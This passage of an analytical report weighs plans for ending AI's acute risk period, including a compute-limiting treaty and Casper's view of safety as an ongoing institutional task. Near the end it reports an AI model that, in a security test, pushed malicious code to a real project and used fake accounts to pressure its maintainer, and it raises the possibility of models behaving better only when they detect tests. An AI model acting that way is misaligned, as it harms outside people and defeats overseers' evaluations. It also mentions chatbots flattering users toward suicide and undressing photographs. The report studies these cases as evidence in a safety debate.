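The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would rule out training another model on that scale. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would track down existing chips, and any collection more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The coalition would pressure countries that refused to comply, first with diplomacy and sanctions,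 and could then disrupt their projects.

The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. The computing power needed for a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Without limits on research, the yearly risk would gradually rise again during the halt.

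Barnett and Scher would end the halt once the field had "justified confidence" that work could resume without catastrophic risk. The treaty proposal's conditions are more specific and include years of success at solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods will work on superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at everything), and strong controls on misuse. These tests are sensible, but they all require judgement, so a government eager to resume could claim to have passed them. Scher and colleagues also admit that the halt might end for a worse reason, if leaders come to fear a secret project more than building superintelligence themselves.

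How a halt ends matters more than how much it reduces risk while it lasts. Suppose the yearly risk is 2% and a halt cuts it to 0.5% for 20 years. The chance of surviving those years rises from 67% to 90%. But if the risk then returns to 2%, the chance of surviving the whole century is only 18%, compared with 13% without the halt. If people use the 20 years to get the later risk down to 0.1%, the chance of surviving the century is 84%.

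Most of the 2026 proposals are milder, and they differ in how the risk period ends. The AI Futures Project recommends, but does not predict, the scenario in *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries keep developing AI, but slowly.

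In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for changing the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not yet asking for a change of pace. Their proposal is close to the Off Switch, and it doesn't specify when to use the tools or when to stop.

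In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposed legislation that included a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable new model could not be used to improve later ones. The period would end automatically unless an agency extended it. A separate rule would let the government block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

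Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Even if they are right, a five-month delay in reaching a world with a 2% yearly risk would avoid less than one percentage point of risk, unless people used the time to make that world safer.

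Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. Lifland replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Scher and colleagues had guessed that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. That would be long enough for the waits Amodei wants, but the decades of waiting MIRI wants would need China's agreement.

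It is uncertain whether negotiators could reach such an agreement in time. In a 2022 exchange with Bensinger, the policy researcher Haydn Belfield noted that the Biological Weapons Convention took about four years from Britain's proposal to signature, and the New START nuclear treaty took about two. Bensinger expected only one to five years between AI first matching the best scientists and far surpassing them. On those figures, governments could agree a treaty in time only if they started early.

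A treaty that tracks chips and researchers for decades could also help a tyrant. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave power with one to ten people. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty to a race, but it doesn't show the coalition would stay accountable. Letting the companies set the pace is a problem too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

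### The plans against Casper's requirements

The comparison below is this report's own, since Casper's post does not discuss these plans. It applies his five requirements to each plan, assuming the plan works roughly as its supporters hope. The plans can also be combined. For example, a halt would give defenders time to prepare.

| Requirement | Pivotal act | Defensive deployment | Enforced halt |
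|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | One group stops all others, and has to go on doing so | Matters less, but reckless developers must stay behind | Governments keep everyone from the most dangerous work while the halt lasts |
| Benevolence | Depends almost entirely on the group that acts | Depends on many defenders, some of whom may put profit first | Depends on the leading governments, which can watch each other |
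| Stability | Uncertain, since the group needs to hold power without abusing it | No single regime to overthrow, but defenders can lose their lead | Weak if members cheat, leave or stop believing in the danger |
| Alignment | Essential before the act, in a very powerful system | Essential for the defending systems, and again for each new generation | Not needed to begin, but needed before the halt can safely end |
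| Resilience | Little help, and a failed act could itself be fatal | The main strength of the plan | Little direct help, but more time to prepare |

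## Casper's change of view in 2025 and 2026, and the case against it

Supporters of all these plans hope to reach a time when the acute danger is over. Casper had given up that goal by March 2025, when he posted *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He argued that people will have to keep working on AI safety for as long as they have the technology, and that most of the work is institutional.

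Casper started from the question "What are your timelines?", which people in the field constantly ask each other to find out how soon they expect very powerful AI. He thought the question assumed a single critical moment when humanity either secures its future or loses it, whereas he expected a long series of developments.

### Monopoly or proliferation

Casper wrote that if humanity survives TAI, either one coalition will monopolise it worldwide or it will proliferate. He thought a monopoly was unlikely, because existing power structures are hard to overthrow and a group that could dominate the world might not do so. Nuclear weapons could have allowed a form of global control in the 1940s, but no country achieved it. Powerful new technologies have also spread in the past, and AI seems to be spreading in the same way.

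Some countries could get the technology without everyone getting it, a possibility that the two options leave out. Nuclear weapons fit it best, since fewer than ten countries have them eighty years after their invention. AI models are much easier to copy than enriched uranium, so Casper is probably right to expect them to spread further. But even if nobody achieves world domination, it doesn't follow that everyone gets the technology, and the halt proposals aim for something in between.

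Nuclear technology is also Casper's main example of why alignment is not enough. Reactors reliably make energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to, so the technical problem of "nuclear alignment" is nearly solved. He is glad that disasters at power plants are rare, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional rather than technical reasons.

He argued that alignment would be sufficient for safety only if the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if there were no catastrophes from systemic effects, meaning harm that comes from the whole economy or society rather than from anyone's particular decision. But once TAI has spread, some developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. Casper also thought that describing the danger as a technical one was convenient for AI companies, because their solution is to build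 and align the AI themselves, which could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

Casper wanted the field to focus on building governments' capacity, making developers more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters. In 2022 he had treated exclusivity as a requirement for ending the risk period, but now he expected it to fail. By his earlier reasoning, this made perpetual risk substantially more likely, so he asked how to live with the danger. Resilience, which he had once considered "really nice to have", became one of his main goals. He still believed that alignment was not enough, and he had also come to doubt that more of it would help.

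### Rarer and more endurable incidents

In June 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, interviewed Casper, who was about to become an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard. Casper put his "P(Doom)", the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparable, at 5–10%, while Shapira put his at about 50%. Casper thought even 5% was enough to make preventing existential risk the top priority.

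He still expected an acute risk period, but he imagined the risk peaking fairly low and then declining gradually, so surviving any particular decade would not be a good sign that the world was safe from then on. He compared this to the 1960s, a terrible decade for nuclear risk that the world survived while remaining vulnerable to nuclear war to this day.

His best evidence that safe systems don't make a safe world came from image generators. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it filtered the training data and users' requests, allowed access only through its own service, and banned accounts that misused the model. Casper, who has studied deepfakes, told Shapira he had never found any hint that an online community consistently used DALL-E 2 to make them. Stable Diffusion, the model he had left off his list in 2022, came out that August. It was about as good as DALL-E 2, but anyone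 could download it, and its developers had trained it on largely unfiltered internet data that included a lot of pornography. Other people built better models and wrote guides, and by 2026 it was easy to make a fake nude of a real person without their consent.

OpenAI's safeguards worked, but after four months they protected almost nobody. Casper concluded that if an AI system can do something harmful, people should assume that a system with the same ability will eventually exist without safeguards, and should try to make incidents rarer and "more endurable". He compared this to crime, which no society expects to abolish, and he finds it acceptable that police and courts play "Whac-A-Mole forever".

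Society survives each deepfake or crime and can learn from it, which isn't true of an existential catastrophe. A police force that prevented 99% of burglaries would be doing very well, but the same success rate against attempts to end civilisation would leave the world in serious danger if there were many attempts. Casper's strategy therefore depends heavily on society being able to survive incidents, and much less on incidents being rare.

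The scientist Michael Nielsen, who agrees with Casper about much else, gave a reason to worry about this in a 2025 essay. He asked whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. (Bostrom calls the idea that such a technology exists the vulnerable world hypothesis.) One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Several scientists stopped working towards them after concluding that they might cause mass extinction. Superintelligence could find such recipes much sooner and let people with little expertise use them. Safeguards on the AI might not last. Nielsen cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

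Like Casper, Nielsen thinks the danger comes from the power AI confers, no matter who holds it, and that much alignment work makes that power arrive sooner. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for alignment, because an AI that does what customers want is a better product. They have far less reason to pay to keep dangerous technologies from spreading, so the world gets too little of that kind of safety.

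But Nielsen is more pessimistic than Casper about dealing with problems as they come up. He thinks this approach will work well in the short term, as it has for thousands of earlier inventions, but is much harder to defend over the medium term, because a sudden jump in capability can overwhelm institutions. His example is Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. If a recipe for ruin exists, the first incident might leave no one able to respond.

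One reader of Nielsen's essay suggested aligning a superintelligence to the principle of not developing technologies that human institutions can't handle. The reader noted that people often foresee such dangers early, as physicists did when they thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission. This could work for a superintelligence without rivals. If many groups each had a superintelligence, all of them would have to adopt the principle, and the history of Stable Diffusion suggests that some wouldn't.

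### Slowing down, and doing less alignment research

Casper supports slowing AI down. He told Shapira that he would be very happy to see an international treaty to pause the development of superintelligence, and that if he were dictator he would make AI progress ten times slower for the foreseeable future. In practice, he favours taxing AI companies, regulating them and making them liable for more of the harm they cause. He had some sympathy for the worry that postponing failures makes them worse, but he still thought a slowdown was the best bet.

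More unusually, he also said that he would probably press a button that halted research on aligning AI systems smarter than people. The button would also halt research on automating alignment work and on "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. He would keep research that removes dangerous abilities from models. His own technical work includes safeguards that keep working after someone retrains an open-weight model on harmful data. Such safeguards would give the world a limited form of exclusivity, because the model would spread without its most dangerous abilities.

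His argument against the rest is based on the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use, because people used more power when it was cheaper. Casper thinks alignment may work the same way. If companies believe they can build very powerful systems at less risk, they will build more of them and deploy them faster, and the total risk may rise.

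This is possible, but companies would have to respond very strongly to the improvement in safety. Suppose a company would deploy ten powerful systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, for a total risk of nearly 10%. If alignment research cuts the chance per system to 0.1%, the company would have to deploy about 100 systems to reach the same total risk. With 50 systems, the risk would be about 5%. Casper said he struggled to see how the world was not in this situation, but he gave no estimate of how strongly companies respond. The effect could be that large if alignment also makes the systems useful enough to sell, or if companies greatly overestimate how much safer the systems have become. The argument is therefore stronger against research that mostly improves products or reassures people than against research that greatly reduces the danger.

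### Whether alignment is already good enough

A reply Casper wrote under his 2025 essay helps explain his willingness to give up this research. Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, had objected that alignment is necessary, though not sufficient. Without it, Byrnes argued, people will eventually have a recipe for making ever more powerful AI systems that don't care whether humans live or die, more and more people will get hold of it, and following it will be very profitable. Casper replied that better alignment probably wasn't necessary, because "it's more likely than not that we're already sufficiently good at it".

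Byrnes was right that this was a separate claim that deserved its own essay. The nuclear analogy can't support it, because a bomb has no goals and engineers have decades of experience with reactors. The analogy shows what could still go wrong after AI alignment is solved, but not that anyone has solved it. The proliferation Casper expects would also make Byrnes's worry more serious, because methods for building misaligned AI would spread too.

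Casper's main argument was that very few catastrophes will come from people who follow the best safety practices of their time. In the interview he gave three recent failures as evidence. A version of ChatGPT flattered users to the point of sometimes encouraging suicide, and xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and later altered photographs to undress the people in them. He thought researchers knew enough by the end of 2023 to avoid the first two, and that xAI could have avoided the third by not allowing it. For every catastrophe caused by a careful developer's honest mistake, he expected 10 or 100 caused by carelessness or malice.

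Byrnes also thought it unlikely that a catastrophe would come from someone following best practice, but he still expected superintelligence to cause human extinction. He compared this to virology, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology has studied dangerous viruses with inadequate precautions. Inventing better precautions was still worthwhile. Some people should make them cheaper and easier to use while others press laboratories to adopt them, and the same is true of alignment. A method that adds almost no expense can prevent accidents at both careless and careful companies, so Casper's ratio doesn't measure the value of alignment research.

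Casper answered that he wasn't against alignment solutions existing, and that he was writing mainly for frontier companies and their allies, who he thought focused on alignment out of proportion to its usefulness. That is a much weaker claim than saying alignment is already good enough. Byrnes answered the charge that the field neglects governance by pointing out that many of its leading organisations already work on it. Another commenter worked on technical safety because it suited their skills, but gave most of their donations to governance. People with different skills can do both kinds of work at once, but the two fields compete for money and for newcomers who could do either.

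Two investigations from October 2026 are evidence against the stronger claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so it doesn't show that the models were misaligned, only that a leading company could not demonstrate that they weren't.

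Safety that depends on models' limited ability also ends as they become more capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again judged the catastrophic risk low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

The second investigation followed an incident in July 2026 at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't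 real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

The incident partly supports Casper's view. The testers had left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, and a better-sealed test would have prevented the incident. But nobody told the model to attack a stranger, and the company that trained it puts more effort into alignment than most, so it is hard to describe this as a failure to use methods that everyone already had.

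Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models detecting the tests. Better training would support Casper's view that developers can patch such problems as they find them. If the models were only detecting the tests, the improvement might disappear in real use.

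Shapira thought the real disagreement was about whether people would get another chance after a serious mistake. Casper expects that people can stop, fix a system and try again, while Shapira expects the first serious mistake with a superintelligence to be final. Present methods may be good enough if people can try again, but the evidence from 2026 suggests they aren't otherwise. Casper added that even a sudden AI takeover would probably start with someone who had ignored the available safeguards, which may be true but assumes those safeguards would have worked.

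### Whether the struggle lasts only a few decades

Another commenter on the 2025 essay objected to the word "neverending", expecting a pivotal period of a few decades at most, during which humanity would hand over control to a more capable successor, such as AI systems or people with enhanced intelligence. The commenter argued that much of today's institutional trouble would then no longer matter, because being smarter solves most coordination problems. On this view, alignment would matter a great deal, because whether the successor shared humanity's preferences would be partly a technical question.

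Casper replied that he didn't think normal institutions were likely to lose control to a small regime, and that people could easily use such a view to justify harmful actions. The commenter had not meant a small regime. The commenter wrote that institutions had already changed with the internet and widespread democracy, and that systems much smarter than people would change them again. Casper apologised for any suggestion that the commenter wanted humanity to lose control, but he never answered the point about intelligence.

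Some coordination problems come from ignorance or poor planning, and greater intelligence should help with those. Others come from conflicting interests, and even two brilliant rivals can end up in an arms race if neither can trust the other to stop. Advanced AI might help them verify an agreement, but it might also help them cheat. The commenter is right that institutions in 2060 may look nothing like today's, so we shouldn't assume that the present difficulties are permanent. But the new institutions won't necessarily be better at restraining people who want to do harm.

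### Whether the risk has to add up to certainty

Casper told Shapira that a curve of the probability density of extinction in each year would "eventually integrate to one". This means that the total area under the curve, which is the chance that extinction ever happens, would be one, making extinction certain. That may be true of extinction from all causes, since the universe may not support life for ever, but it needn't be true of catastrophes caused by AI.

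Let *h(t)* be the yearly risk at time *t* and *S(t)* the chance of surviving until then. Casper's curve is *h(t)* × *S(t)*. The area under it is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where *H* is the sum of the yearly risks over all time, so the area equals one only if *H* is infinite.

His curve is also a poor way to tell whether the danger has passed, because it falls towards zero even if the world never gets safer. If the yearly risk stays at 0.1%, the chance that the catastrophe happens in the first year is 0.1%, but the chance that it happens in the thousandth year is only about 0.04%, because it will probably have happened already.

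Now suppose that the yearly risk itself has the shape Casper described, peaking at a low 0.2% and then falling by 2% of its value each year. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is then about 9.5%. Only about a fifth of that risk comes in the first decade after the peak, so Casper would be right that surviving one decade proves little. But after about 260 years the yearly risk would be down to 1 in 100,000 and still falling, and it would be reasonable to say that the acute danger had ended.

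The risk period could end this way even if the work of keeping AI safe never did. Cities always have to treat their drinking water, but cholera is not an acute danger in a city that does it well. The outcome depends on whether the maintenance keeps reducing the yearly risk or only holds it steady. Playing Whac-A-Mole with a constant success rate against a constant number of attacks leaves a perpetual risk, however low the failure rate. Casper didn't say which he expected. If his 5–10% covers all future AI catastrophes, he must expect the yearly risk to fall fast enough for the total to stay small. If it covers only the next few decades, a catastrophe could still be almost certain after that.
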